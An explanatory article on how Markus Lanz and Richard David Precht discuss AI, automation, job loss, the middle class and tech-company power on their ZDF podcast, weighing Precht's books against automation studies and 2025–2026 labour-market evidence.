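# Markus Lanz and Richard David Precht on AI, job loss and its social consequences

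## The podcast, its hosts and the record of what they said

Markus Lanz, a journalist and talk-show host, and Richard David Precht, a philosopher and bestselling author, present *Lanz + Precht*, a weekly German-language podcast of the public broadcaster ZDF. Among other topics, they argue about what automation and artificial intelligence (AI) do to paid work, who profits from the change, and whether a basic income or school reform would soften the consequences. Precht already had a theory on these matters when he came to the podcast, and he has set it out in three books. Lanz has written no comparable books, so his views on AI have to come from his remarks in conversation.

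### The hosts

Lanz has presented the talk show *Markus Lanz* on ZDF since June 2008. The show runs for 75 minutes three nights a week and has passed 2,000 editions. Four or five guests sit together in the studio, and Lanz, a generalist, usually questions them one at a time about politics, a new film, a sporting event or a life story.

Precht studied in Cologne and became widely known with *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* ("Who Am I – and If So, How Many?"), a popular introduction to philosophy. He was an honorary professor of philosophy at Leuphana University in Lüneburg from 2011 to 2023 and holds a similar post at the Hanns Eisler music university in Berlin. Since September 2012 he has had his own ZDF programme, *Precht*, in which he talks to prominent guests from politics, society and culture on subjects from the concept of freedom to the financial crisis. He is also writing a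 history of philosophy in several volumes, the fourth of which appeared in 2023. Before the podcast, he had already called for an "educational revolution" in *Anna, die Schule und der liebe Gott* ("Anna, School and the Good Lord", 2013), with projects across year groups and no conventional grades.

### The podcast

The regular series of Lanz and Precht's *LANZ & PRECHT* (2021) started in early September 2021. Episodes normally come out on Fridays, and counting back weekly from number 229, which appeared on 23 January 2026, gives 10 September 2021 for the first. A directory entry lists Tuesday, 31 August 2021 as the start of publication, but that date probably belongs to a trailer. The podcast was still called *LANZ & PRECHT* in January 2026, but by the end of April the ampersand had become a plus sign.

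ZDF publishes the podcast *Lanz + Precht* and provides two of its editors, while Mhoch2 and Podstars by OMR share the production credit. Its blurb describes a weekly exchange between two people who like each other and do not always agree. Episodes last about 50 to 65 minutes and usually have no guest. Guests do join the hosts for "winter conversations" around the turn of the year, most recently the psychologist Leon Windscheid and the political scientist and futures researcher Florence Gaub.

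Lanz and Precht do disagree, as promised, at least on some subjects. The podcast's show notes, reproduced on the audio platform Audible, describe a dispute from March 2026 about how much the state should regulate. Precht saw merit in bans and pointed to those on smoking in public places and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, while Lanz thought bans were the wrong approach. Two weeks later Lanz called Germany's exit from nuclear power one of the original mistakes behind the country's problems, and Precht vigorously contradicted him.

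It is hard to establish how many people listen to the podcast. ZDF's *Lanz+Precht* page gives no audience figure, and Rephonic's *LANZ & PRECHT*, an entry in a podcast directory, leaves the listener count blank. *„Steile These“* (2026), an article in the Cologne tabloid Express, lists Spotify, Apple Podcasts and a video version on ZDF's YouTube channel. ZDF's news site also publishes clips of about a minute from the episodes, and Express reports single remarks by either host as news. Some of their remarks on AI will therefore have reached people who never heard the rest of the episode.

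Lanz and Precht discuss AI occasionally on the podcast. Between 26 December 2025 and 14 May 2026 they released 21 numbered episodes, most of them on war, Donald Trump, German politics or everyday life. AI appears in the show notes for only two.

### Precht's three books on digital change

Precht wrote all three books before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They deal with automation, robots and AI in general, so his views on chatbots that write and program have to come from later sources.

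In *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* ("Hunters, Herdsmen, Critics", 2018) he argues that digital technology will make much paid work superfluous, and that politicians should secure everyone's livelihood with a basic income so that this change makes people freer. The title alludes to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who imagined a society in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, tend cattle in the evening and write criticism after dinner, without having to make any of these a profession.

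*Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life", 2020) deals least with economics of the three. Its thesis is that machines calculate but do not live or feel, so people should neither hand moral decisions over to them nor mistake technical optimisation for the purpose of human life.

*Freiheit für alle* ("Freedom for All", March 2022) combines the two lines of argument. Precht argues that machines will take over a large part of office work as well as factory work, so society can and should stop organising itself around the compulsion to earn a wage. He has also toured with a talk of the same title. Its announcement leaves open whether the end of work as we know it will bring a realm of freedom or subtler constraints, and a basic income or a new struggle for existence.

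Lanz and Precht devoted episode 34 of the podcast to work and basic income. At one episode a week, it would have appeared in the second half of April 2022, only weeks after the book came out. Precht was still presenting his theory to the public, and Lanz was one of the first to question him about it.

### The terms of the debate

Arguments about machines and jobs often go wrong because people use the same words to mean different things. "Half of all jobs are at risk" may mean that software could do half the tasks, that half the workers will be dismissed, or that half the population will end up without work. The following terms distinguish these meanings.

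| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | AI systems that produce text, images or code on request | A clerk asks ChatGPT for a reply to a complaint and gets a finished letter |
| Replacement potential (*Ersetzungspotenzial*) | The share of a job's tasks that existing technology could do; not a forecast of job losses | Software could do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks: the potential is 60 percent, even if the bookkeeper stays |
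| Displacement | The loss of paid work because machines take over its tasks | An insurer automates its claims department and dismisses ten people |
| Compensation | New paid work, through new products, lower prices or higher demand, that offsets displacement | The insurer's policies become cheaper, more people buy them, and it hires advisers |
| Wage labour | Work done for pay, as distinct from care, voluntary or self-chosen activity | A nurse on a hospital ward does wage labour; the same nurse looking after a parent at home does not |
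| Unconditional basic income (*bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*) | A regular state payment to every individual, without a means test or a duty to work | A student, a cashier and a millionaire each receive the same sum every month |
| Meaning society (*Sinngesellschaft*) | Precht's term for a society organised around meaningful activity instead of wage labour | Someone who could live without a salary trains a youth football team and regards that as their occupation |

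Displacement and compensation can happen at the same time in the same firm, and the number of jobs depends on the balance between them. Even where the replacement potential is high, jobs may remain because the employer finds the technology too expensive, customers insist on a person, or the remaining tasks grow to fill the working day.

### The episodes

The table lists the episodes whose content is on record and that deal with AI, work, class, technology companies or young people's media use. The entries for January to May 2026 are based on the show notes, the July entry on a press report, and the December entry on the text accompanying a video clip. The sources for July and December do not give an episode number, and the dates listed for those two entries are the dates of the report and the clip.

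| Date | Episode | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of April 2022 | 34 | Work and basic income, soon after *Freiheit für alle* |
| 23 January 2026 | 229 | Class, starting from the philosopher Hanno Sauer's book *Klasse*; in the note on Audible, Lanz sees the middle class under pressure and Precht fears an "hourglass society", with a thin middle |
| 6 February 2026 | 231 | Whether Germans work too little; Precht finds AI's promise of ever less work still unfulfilled |
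| 30 April 2026 | 243 | AI in war; the note on Audible asks about the role of the US company Palantir and its chief executive, Alexander Karp |
| 7 May 2026 | 244 | The attention economy, and what hours on social networks mean for children and teenagers |
| 14 May 2026 | 245 | Trump's MAGA movement after Trump, the super-rich, and the real and perceived "losers of progress" |
| 10 July 2026 (report) | – | The downsides of AI; as Express reported, Lanz declared the American AI euphoria over |
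| 5 December 2026 (clip) | – | Elon Musk's vision of humanoid robots that replace millions of jobs, and the meaning of work |

Audible's episode lists show only a handful of recent entries, and the one from February 2026 goes back only to Christmas 2025, so the jump from 2022 to 2026 does not mean that the hosts dropped the subject for almost four years. None of the 2026 episodes in the table is about schools as such, though the one on attention spans comes closest. The hosts did discuss both robots and office careers at the end of the year. Beside the clip on Musk, ZDFheute's page *Lanz über Musks KI-Visionen* lists another in which Lanz and Precht discuss a job crisis among graduates and whether AI is destroying safe careers.

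### How far the record reaches

The record of what the two men have argued consists of Precht's books, the show notes, press reports and one academic commentary. These sources differ greatly in weight.

The books are the best evidence because a reader can follow their arguments from premises to conclusion, but they cover only one host and go no further than March 2022.

A show note gives much less detail. The one for episode 231 covers 55 minutes of conversation in about a hundred words. In it, Precht doubts calls for longer hours and asks how an undertaker is supposed to work ten percent more. Lanz replies that economists of different schools agree that Germany has a problem with working hours and sick leave. The note doesn't show whether either of them gave way in the rest of the conversation. Without a transcript, readers can't assume that a host said nothing about a topic just because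 the note omits it.

Many notes also consist largely of unattributed questions. The note on AI in war includes the questions of what dystopia we are heading for and whether autonomous drones will soon kill people, without attributing either to Lanz or Precht. On the page for the December clip, ZDFheute also asks whether Musk's scenario misjudges the real meaning of work, which sounds very much like Precht, but the wording is the broadcaster's. The only opinion attributed to anyone on that page is Lanz's comment in the headline, "Das ist irre irritierend" (roughly, "that is wildly unsettling").

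Press reports quote at greater length but select what is quotable. They also cover what the hosts do elsewhere. In July 2026 Precht was a guest on another podcast, "Apokalypse & Filterkaffee". Express' *„Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial“* (2026) reports that he named the rapid loss of culture as the greatest danger of AI and dismissed fears of an evil machine enslaving humanity. This is good evidence of Precht's view but not of Lanz's, since Lanz did not take part in the conversation.

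A further complication with Lanz is that his job is to ask questions, and an interviewer may press a fear he does not share, or play down one he does, to get a better answer. For ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* he invited four guests to discuss robots and AI agents, programs that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) reported a researcher, an ethicist and a digital expert arguing about the risks.

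Lanz keeps some of that habit on the podcast, where he is supposed to be a participant. In the July episode he asked whether AI might be finished before it had properly begun, and Precht would not go that far. Because Lanz was asking a question, this should not be listed among his convictions. In the same conversation, however, he made two claims of his own. He stated flatly that the great AI boom was "completely over", even if the stock markets did not show it yet. He also guessed, in what he called a bold thesis, that the next American presidential race could go to whoever promises to protect the population from AI.

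## The argument that machines will displace office work

Precht signed the introduction to *Freiheit für alle* in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT appeared. Precht expected automation to reach banks, insurers, energy suppliers and administrations much faster than factories, where firms were still struggling to get their new systems to work together. He does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

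1. Software can do routine mental work.
2. Firms will use it wherever it saves them money.
3. Many of the people it displaces cannot retrain for the work that remains.
4. New jobs will not make up for the lost ones this time, although they did after earlier technical revolutions.

The first two claims imply that individual firms will displace workers. If the third and fourth are wrong, those workers will find other jobs, and wage labour as a whole will not become scarce.

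### The premises in Precht's own cases

Precht illustrates the first premise with examples from several occupations. Controllers check a company's figures and look for savings, dispatchers organise the movement of goods, and computers could in theory already do most of both jobs. In an insurance company, software can predict which claims will cause trouble and check the bills and receipts that assessors now read. Most of a tax adviser's cases resemble one another. Junior lawyers in large firms spend months searching emails, memos and contracts, which search programs can do in a fraction of the time. He thinks learning software differs from earlier machines because it varies its own behaviour and can take on an ever wider range of tasks.

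Banks are his main example for the second premise. He argued that low interest rates would force every bank to look for all possible savings on staff. Branches would close first, and then software would eliminate the back-office jobs to which banks had moved their former counter clerks. Part of this reasoning was soon out of date, because the European Central Bank began raising interest rates four months after the book came out. Precht also describes how jobs can be displaced with hardly any AI. Customers who book their own flights or make their own transfers do unpaid work that was once an employee's job, much as shoppers have done since self-service supermarkets spread in the 1960s.

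His doubts about retraining rest on judgement rather than data. He asks how many bank employees are willing and able to become experts in private banking, let alone develop banking apps. He also doubts that new work will make up for the work lost to machines. An optimist may expect tax advisers to use the hours they save to give better advice, but he asks whether clients will need that advice and pay for it.

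Precht conceded that there was no visible mass unemployment in Germany or other Western industrial countries in 2021. He thought this was because the process was still at an early stage, in which many firms had bought intelligent software but few had achieved the savings they hoped for. He was already worried about the growth of badly paid, insecure work, and claimed that only 51 percent of working people in Germany had a job with full social insurance. This seems inconsistent with figures he uses elsewhere. The German employment institute IAB counted 7.9 million employees as a quarter of all those with social insurance, which makes about 31 million, or roughly 70 percent of the 45 million people he gives as the total workforce.

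### The studies he relies on

The best known of his sources is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. They started with 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled only 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks and a 0 if it could not. Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine characteristics representing things computers did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labelled occupations and used it to calculate a probability of automation for all 702. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high-risk.

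To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half the labelled occupations and had it classify the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score shows that the experts' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but it doesn't measure whether they were right about the future. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* also identifies cases where the model contradicted the experts. For instance, they had labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the model gave the occupation a 94 percent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne intended the model to correct mistaken labels, but these were the occupations about which they had felt most confident.

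Precht gets several points of the study wrong. He says Frey and Osborne examined all 702 occupations and calculated how fast the technology would spread, what it would cost and how its price compared with wages. But they left out future wages and the price of capital, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The study therefore supports his first premise but not his second. He also turns their horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" into a deadline of 2033.

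The study also does not support Precht's view that automation increasingly threatens demanding office work, and he added the example of junior lawyers himself. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill jobs. They rated the risk as high for paralegals but low for lawyers, because they thought legal research software would help lawyers for some time before it could replace them.

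Precht lists many other forecasts, but several use the Oxford method or a similar one, so they hardly count as independent confirmation. For Germany, the bank ING-DiBa arrived at 59 percent of jobs and the consultancy A. T. Kearney at 45 percent. Precht himself remarks that consultants earn more when they predict a larger upheaval.

The IAB's work is better evidence for Germany. *Regionale Branchen- und Berufsstrukturen prägen die Substituierbarkeitspotenziale* (Dengler, Matthes and Wydra-Somaggio, 2018) calculates the share of each occupation's core tasks that computers could do, and classes an occupation's replacement potential as high if that share is above 70 percent. Between 2013 and 2016 the proportion of employees in such occupations rose from about 15 to 25 percent. Precht misreports the 70 percent as a probability, writing that a quarter of employees have an occupation that computers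 could replace with a probability of more than 70 percent.

The IAB figures by industry also only partly fit his emphasis on offices. Dengler and colleagues found that 54 percent of employees in manufacturing worked in occupations with high potential. The share was 48 percent in banking and insurance and only 8 percent in public administration.

The third study deals with actual job losses. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, two US-based economists, compared US regions that had adopted many industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 with regions that had adopted few. Precht cites their result as 3.3 jobs lost per robot, along with lower wages, and rightly stresses that it describes the past and is not a forecast. The figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of dismissals. The result is strong evidence that lost jobs can go unreplaced for years. But it concerns robots in factories, and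 applying it to software in a tax office requires an argument that the study does not contain.

### What German economists objected

Precht says hardly anyone contested the Oxford study as fiercely as German economists did. By his account, they objected first that a technology can work without being profitable or acceptable. For example, software can estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, but German law would hardly allow courts to use it in all cases. Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen*, also named economic, ethical and legal obstacles, and found that occupations change more slowly than the technology available to them.

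Economists also objected to treating automation potential as job losses. The IAB's own researchers agree. Dengler (2019), in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, expected occupations to change and only rarely to disappear. But critics of the alarm make the same mistake. The research consultancy IW Consult listed the IAB's 15 percent for 2013 as a "loss" in a literature summary meant to show that the danger was small.

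Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a new calculation to address this objection. Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, as if all secretaries did the same work. The three economists looked instead at the tasks of individual workers, which can differ widely between people with the same job title. IW Consult gives their result for Germany as 12 percent of jobs. It also cites a related study by Holger Bonin and colleagues, who obtained 42 percent when they rated occupations and 12 percent when they rated tasks. *Anforderungen an die Qualifikation und Berufsausbildung*, a presentation on the website of the Greens in Baden-Württemberg's state parliament, gives the corresponding American figure as 9 percent. The lower figures are more plausible for the technology of the time. But Bonin and colleagues still started from the Oxford probabilities, which relied on experts' opinion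 in 2013 about what computers would be unable to do.

Precht has two answers to these objections. First, he says the IAB counted only existing technology, so its estimates of automation potential leave out every later advance. Second, he expects chaos in all industrial countries even if only half of what the various institutes predicted comes true. The first answer has turned out to be good. In the second, he again treats a potential for automation as a prediction of unemployment.

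The remaining objections are about history and population. In 1978 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* put a robot holding a limp worker on its cover and declared that progress causes unemployment. Yet typesetters became media designers, and cash machines changed the work of bank clerks without causing mass layoffs. Deutschlandfunk's *Angst vor der Job-Apokalypse* (2026) likewise introduces the subject by saying that the fear is ancient and that things have so far always turned out differently. Precht also reports that about 5 percent fewer people in Germany will need a job by 2030. That would offset a loss of about 5 percent of jobs, but he fears a much larger loss.

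Precht accuses the economists of projecting the past into the future. He says that leading thinkers in eighteenth-century France regarded farming as the only lasting source of progress and the industrial revolution as a bubble. He adds that people overestimate what a technology will do in a few years and underestimate what it will do in the long run. This is a fair warning against complacency, but the French example does not support his fourth premise. Those thinkers underestimated the machines, and the society that followed had far more wage labour than before.

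### How much demand would have to grow

Whether compensation works depends partly on how much demand grows. Suppose ten people in a tax firm serve 500 clients, and software takes over 40 percent of their hours. The firm then needs only six people to serve the same clients. To keep all ten busy, it needs 833 clients, or 67 percent more. If demand grows by 30 percent, it needs about eight people.

If *s* is the share of hours that software takes over and *g* is the growth in demand, the number of staff is multiplied by (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*). Employment stays the same when *g* = *s* / (1 − *s*). If software takes over 10 percent of the hours, demand has to grow by 11 percent to keep employment the same, but at 70 percent it has to grow by 233 percent.

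Lower prices could bring in part of that demand. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, a fee of €1,000 falls to €600. Then 833 clients pay about €500,000 a year, as much as the 500 paid before. In this simple case, all ten keep their jobs as long as clients still spend the same total on tax advice. The growth also has to come from the market as a whole, because a firm that takes clients from a competitor moves the job losses there.

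Precht has a point about the tax advisers, since nobody needs 67 percent more tax returns. But small businesses that could never afford an adviser may want one at €600, and existing clients may ask for advice they used to go without. Neither side can know in advance how much demand will grow in every occupation, and the answer may well differ between tax offices, courts and banks.

### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

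Generative AI has considerably strengthened the first premise, since it drafts letters, summarises files and writes code, often at a level few people expected in 2021. Whether it can do whole jobs is less clear. In *Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer\*innen von KI?* (2025), a podcast by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's trade unions, the sociologist Florian Butollo points out that most studies with large productivity gains test a single process, such as writing a press release, whereas employees switch between many tasks and have to react to changes. He also cites an American study in which only 5 percent of pilot projects saved an appreciable amount of labour. Models have become much more capable since then, so the study is evidence of how hard firms found it to introduce AI rather than of what the technology can do now.

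Firms do try to save on staff, as the second premise assumes, but several have misjudged what they could save. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that AI would take over two thirds of customer service tasks and replace 700 jobs. *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job* (Reinboth, 2026) reports that Klarna is now hiring customer service staff again. Ford has done the same in quality assurance, and IBM is creating entry-level jobs it had cut. According to Christina Schildmann, Butollo's fellow guest and the foundation's head of research funding, Klarna's chief executive admitted that AI could not replace human advisers, but added "not yet". The rehiring therefore suggests that these firms moved too early, and they may try again.

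Layoffs that employers or journalists attribute to AI also don't necessarily show that AI has taken over the work. When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in 2025, much of the press blamed AI. Butollo notes in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung podcast that the company's chief executive denied this, and suspects that Amazon wanted to save money for its investments in AI. If so, AI led to the job cuts without taking over the employees' work.

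Reinboth finds no sign that AI is causing a general decline in employment in Germany. Firms that use a lot of AI even seem to advertise more new jobs than others. They may only be looking for AI specialists, and the advertised jobs may not add to their total staff, but one would not expect this pattern if the firms were already shrinking. The labour economist Christina Gathmann sees only a slight rise in unemployment due to AI at the European level.

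American data support the same conclusion. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations had changed little by the end of 2025, and that firms using more AI neither dismissed more people nor hired fewer. Reinboth also cites an estimate that AI reduces American employment by a net 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month. He considers this small because 29 million American jobs disappear every year anyway. But 30 million new ones appear, so the country gains about one million jobs a year. Compared with that gain, a loss of 120,000 to 180,000 is noticeable, though far from mass unemployment.

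Entry-level office jobs are the most disputed case. Stanford researchers argue that firms advertise fewer and fewer programming jobs for beginners. Butollo blames the weak economy, and Reinboth shows that tech jobs in Germany began to decline before ChatGPT came out. In the United States the total number of programmers is still growing, even as advertisements for computing jobs fall. The timing in Germany supports Butollo's explanation, at least for the start of the decline. If AI is adding to it, though, the losses will fall on people whom firms never hire, and unemployment among experienced staff will hardly reflect them. Precht thought mainly of bank clerks who cannot retrain and paid less attention to graduates who cannot find a first job. He expected software specialists to be among those who would replace the clerks.

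The best available case on the third premise is customer service in the United States, where jobs do seem to be disappearing without a rise in unemployment. Reinboth concludes that the people affected have found other work. That is likely, but some may have stopped looking, and others may earn less. In 2022, Precht said that people in America who could not keep up with new technology had to accept worse-paid work. In *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne*, Teles (2026) takes a similar view of AI, expecting it to create more jobs than it destroys in the short run, while employers use it to devalue work and push down wages.

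Finally, compensation is visible in some occupations. Reinboth reports that demand for radiologists in the United States seems to be growing because AI is useful in their field. Butollo described his research on marketing agencies on the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung podcast. He found that clients know the agencies use generative AI and expect more from them, so competition leads them to spend the hours they save on extra work. This protects jobs, but the agencies may not earn more for it.

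Customer service has the clearest job losses of the office work that Precht expected to shrink, at least in America. The Yale findings make it unlikely that employment among American bookkeepers, lawyers or bank staff had collapsed by 2025. But Precht was looking about twenty years ahead for banking, administration and legal advice, so it is too early to call these predictions wrong. The evidence does contradict the idea that job losses follow promptly once software can do most of a job's tasks.

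### Creative work was not safe

The forecasters of the 2010s were most wrong about which jobs would be exposed first. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that computers would take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. The main obstacle, in their view, was that someone would have to specify in a program what makes a joke or a picture good. They also noted that machines failed at simple social tasks even when these involved only text. They therefore expected automation to affect transport, production and routine office work first, and creative and social occupations much later. Precht repeated this ranking in 2022 without objection.

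Generative AI got round this obstacle because its models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so developers no longer have to define a good text. Software could then write advertising copy and draw illustrations while people still drove most lorries. The IAB's pre-ChatGPT figures have a similar weakness. In IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau*, occupations that usually require a university degree had the lowest replacement potential in 2019, at 26 percent, compared with 59 percent for unskilled work, even though much of what graduates do is reading, writing and programming.

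In journalism too, exposure to AI has not yet led to wholesale replacement. Lausitzer Rundschau's *KI und Journalismus* (2026) reports fear in German newsrooms and some articles written entirely with AI. Butollo, who studied journalists, found such articles only in niches, while reporters mostly used AI to extend what they could do. Page layout staff have more reason to worry. According to Politik & Kultur's *Es tut mir leid KI, das kann ich nicht tun*, some publishing managers are already looking for savings there, although the programs still do the job clumsily and need a lot of preparation.

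## Inequality, technology companies and what changed with generative AI

Precht never thought the number of jobs was the whole question, and in 2022 he called it a rather narrow one. He used the United States as a warning, writing that its middle class had been crumbling for more than a decade. Many Americans had moved up in society until the 1990s, but now many were moving down. He linked this decline to frustration, distrust of the state and radical views of the world. The losers he had in mind could include people who had never been out of work.

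He also described what he called platform capitalism, in which companies such as eBay, Uber and Airbnb let buyers and sellers, or guests and hosts, find each other without the go-betweens who used to earn a living by connecting them. Software in a bank or a law firm, by contrast, makes an existing service cheaper to provide. Precht concluded that everyday digital technology abolishes whole trades. Customers take over some of the work, and the rest goes to people who occasionally rent out a room or drive passengers.

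The claims that AI widens the gap between owners and workers, that it squeezes the middle class, and that it gives a few companies political power are easily confused, but each could be true without the other two. For example, shareholders could grow much richer without the middle class becoming worse off, and the middle class could shrink while parliaments kept full control of the technology companies.

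### Owners and workers

Precht, rather than Lanz, says that automation will enrich owners at the expense of workers. In 2022 he imagined that if even half of the job forecasts came true, there would be champagne at the stock exchange, shareholders would rub their hands, and the number of people with too little work or none would explode. Wages would also come under pressure, so people who kept their jobs would lose too. He opened the book with a 2015 remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking thought that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produced, or most people could end up terribly poor if the machines' owners resisted sharing it. He thought the trend pointed to the second outcome.

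This argument is conditional on mass displacement, which had not happened by 2026. But owners could also gain at workers' expense without mass unemployment, so the claim is worth testing separately.

The tax firm from the previous section spends €500,000 a year on its ten employees, and its 500 clients pay the same amount in total. If software takes over 40 percent of the hours and the firm keeps six people, its wage bill falls to €300,000, which raises the question of who gets the other €200,000.

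- If clients have nowhere else to go, the firm leaves its fees unchanged and the owner keeps the money.
- If rival firms buy the same software and cut their fees, this firm has to follow, and the clients get the money.
- If only one or two companies sell software that is good enough, they can charge almost €200,000 for it, and their shareholders get the money.

The best objection to Precht is the second case, in which competition makes companies pass savings on to customers, most of whom are workers themselves. Butollo's marketing agencies, which put the hours they saved into extra work for their clients, fit this pattern. The objection is weaker in the third case, where the outcome depends on how many companies can supply good AI. Lower prices also do little for the four employees who have to leave the tax firm.

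No comparable claim can be traced to Lanz. The episode of 14 May 2026 comes closest. Lanz, who was travelling through the United States to film, described politics there as increasingly infantile, a huge entertainment spectacle. In the show note on Audible, a question follows about whether the spectacle distracts from the super-rich, who live on private islands in Florida and pay hardly any tax. The question may well be Lanz's, but the note does not attribute it to either host. It is also about tax, which fortunes made in property can escape as easily as those made in AI, so it does not show that Lanz blames the technology.

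### The middle class

Both hosts worry about the middle class, though only Precht has clearly connected its decline with technology. In 2022 he argued that many people earn decent pay from routine office work. When software takes over that work, he reasoned, far fewer jobs replace it, and they are more demanding roles for supervisors, problem-solvers and decision-makers. Everyone else has to look for lower-level jobs. Precht called the digital revolution a severely underestimated trial by fire for middle-class societies and left open whether Germany would cope better than America.

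In the 23 January 2026 episode on class, Precht called the result an "hourglass society", with many people at the top and bottom and few in between. According to the show note on Audible (2026), he added that such a society always has revolutionary potential. Lanz explained this by saying that the promise of prosperity no longer comes true, which puts the middle class under pressure.

That promise has a history in Germany, where the economics minister Ludwig Erhard published *Wohlstand für Alle* ("Prosperity for All") in 1957. Precht opens *Freiheit für alle* with Erhard's book. He thinks that Western industrial countries overcame scarcity in the 1960s and that everything since has been a matter of distribution. Lanz seems less sure that there is enough to distribute, since his concern about working hours and sick leave is about how much the country produces. So although both men think the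 middle class is in trouble, they probably disagree about why.

The main problem with blaming AI is that, by Precht's own account, the decline of the American middle class began more than ten years before 2022, so generative AI cannot have started it. Earlier software may have contributed, but so may imports from China, weaker trade unions and housing costs, and Precht does not try to separate these causes. He also does not give figures for how many people left the middle class because they became poorer and how many because they became richer.

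Generative AI also makes the hourglass a less obvious forecast. The upper half would consist largely of graduates, and AI can now do much of the work graduates do in their first years. If firms stop hiring beginners in law or programming, the top would shrink too, and the shape would be closer to a pyramid. But AI could also bring some people up into the middle by helping less qualified people write decent contracts or working programs. Neither host has addressed this second possibility in any documented statement.

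In the May episode, Precht returned to the losers of progress. He argued that liberalism has no convincing answer to what should be done with the "felt losers" and the "real losers", and that Trump's MAGA movement therefore has a future even without Trump. The distinction is useful because a wage subsidy would help a clerk who has moved to a worse-paid job, without necessarily calming a neighbour who earns the same as before but fears being next. People also vote for MAGA because of immigration, religion or party loyalty, so its success is poor evidence of how many people technology has harmed.

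### The power of technology companies

A platform that has replaced travel agents has economic power because it can set the commission that hotels pay. It has political power only if it can also get a government to do something the government would otherwise refuse, or if the state cannot manage without the company.

Precht was relaxed about this in 2022. He discussed the "Great Reset", a programme for much closer cooperation between governments and global corporations that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum had announced in 2020. Conspiracy theorists on the left and right took it for a plan to let an economic elite rule in secret. Precht disagreed. He thought its backers were genuinely afraid of global chaos and wanted to save the existing order, along with the old distribution of power and property, and he criticised them mainly for lacking imagination. He even thought business was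 more ready for the new social settlement he had in mind than most members of any parliamentary group in the Bundestag.

The podcast discussed a more alarming example on 30 April 2026, in an episode about AI in war and Palantir, an American company that supplies data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The show note on Audible includes the claim that the massive attack on Iran was possible only because AI had evaluated large amounts of data beforehand. If that is right, and if the government could not have got the analysis elsewhere, its supplier has a kind of influence that no travel platform has. The note also includes the complaint that Germany lacks a public debate about military AI. It does not identify which host made these points, so it is unclear whether Precht has abandoned his earlier calm or Lanz was making the case.

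The objection is that a state is a powerful customer. It can change suppliers, build its own system or pass a law, and an army that uses AI successfully becomes stronger itself. Whether a state depends on a supplier is determined by how easily it could switch. A ministry depends on Palantir if it would need ten years to replace the company, but not if it could do so within a year.

In the only clearly attributed remark on technology and political power from this period, Lanz described a benefit of social media rather than a danger. After Peter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán in Hungary's election in April 2026, Lanz said that social media had helped to make the victory possible, and he was pleased with the result. A few large companies own these networks, and a company that can help an opposition can also harm one, so his remark doesn't refute the worry about their power. But it does show that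 he doesn't see the platforms only as a danger to democracy.

### The July episode

The podcast's fullest documented discussion of AI took place in July 2026. Express' *Markus Lanz hat überraschende Vermutung für US-Wahl* reports that Lanz doubted leading politicians who promise Germany a glorious future and new prosperity from AI. Based on what he had seen in the United States in the preceding weeks, he claimed that the American boom was "completely over", though not yet on the stock exchanges, and that a promise of protection from AI could win the next presidential race.

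Precht partly agreed. In his view, Germans tend to become enthusiastic about something once it has worked elsewhere, and by then it usually no longer works on quite the same scale. He thought they had come to AI rather late, but he did not agree that AI itself might already be finished.

His own complaint was that AI means a fundamental upheaval of society "über die wir nicht reden" ("that we don't talk about"). He said people discuss its economic success but far too little of what else it does. In his view, this silence lets fear and panic grow, which benefits whoever knows how to exploit them. Precht had made a very similar point in 2022, writing that professionals take up worries about inequality and promise simple answers to complicated questions.

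Three months later, Christoph Schell, the head of the robot maker KUKA, made almost the opposite complaint on Lanz's television programme, saying that Germans talk much less about progress than about how to regulate it (Ewald, 2026, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*). Both can be partly right, because a country can argue at length about rules for AI and still say little about what it does to working lives or culture. Precht's remedy of more discussion is also less certain to work than he suggests, because it may calm people but may equally give them new worries.

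### Was Lanz right?

Lanz's statement about the boom could refer to the public mood, share prices or the technology itself, and whether it is true depends on which he meant.

He was closest to right about the public mood. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) names Harwood in North Dakota as the industry's only win. Opponents complained of electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. These objections are as much about living near a data centre as about AI, and somebody who votes against one may well use ChatGPT. Still, the votes show that a promise to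 keep out at least part of the AI industry can win elections in very different places.

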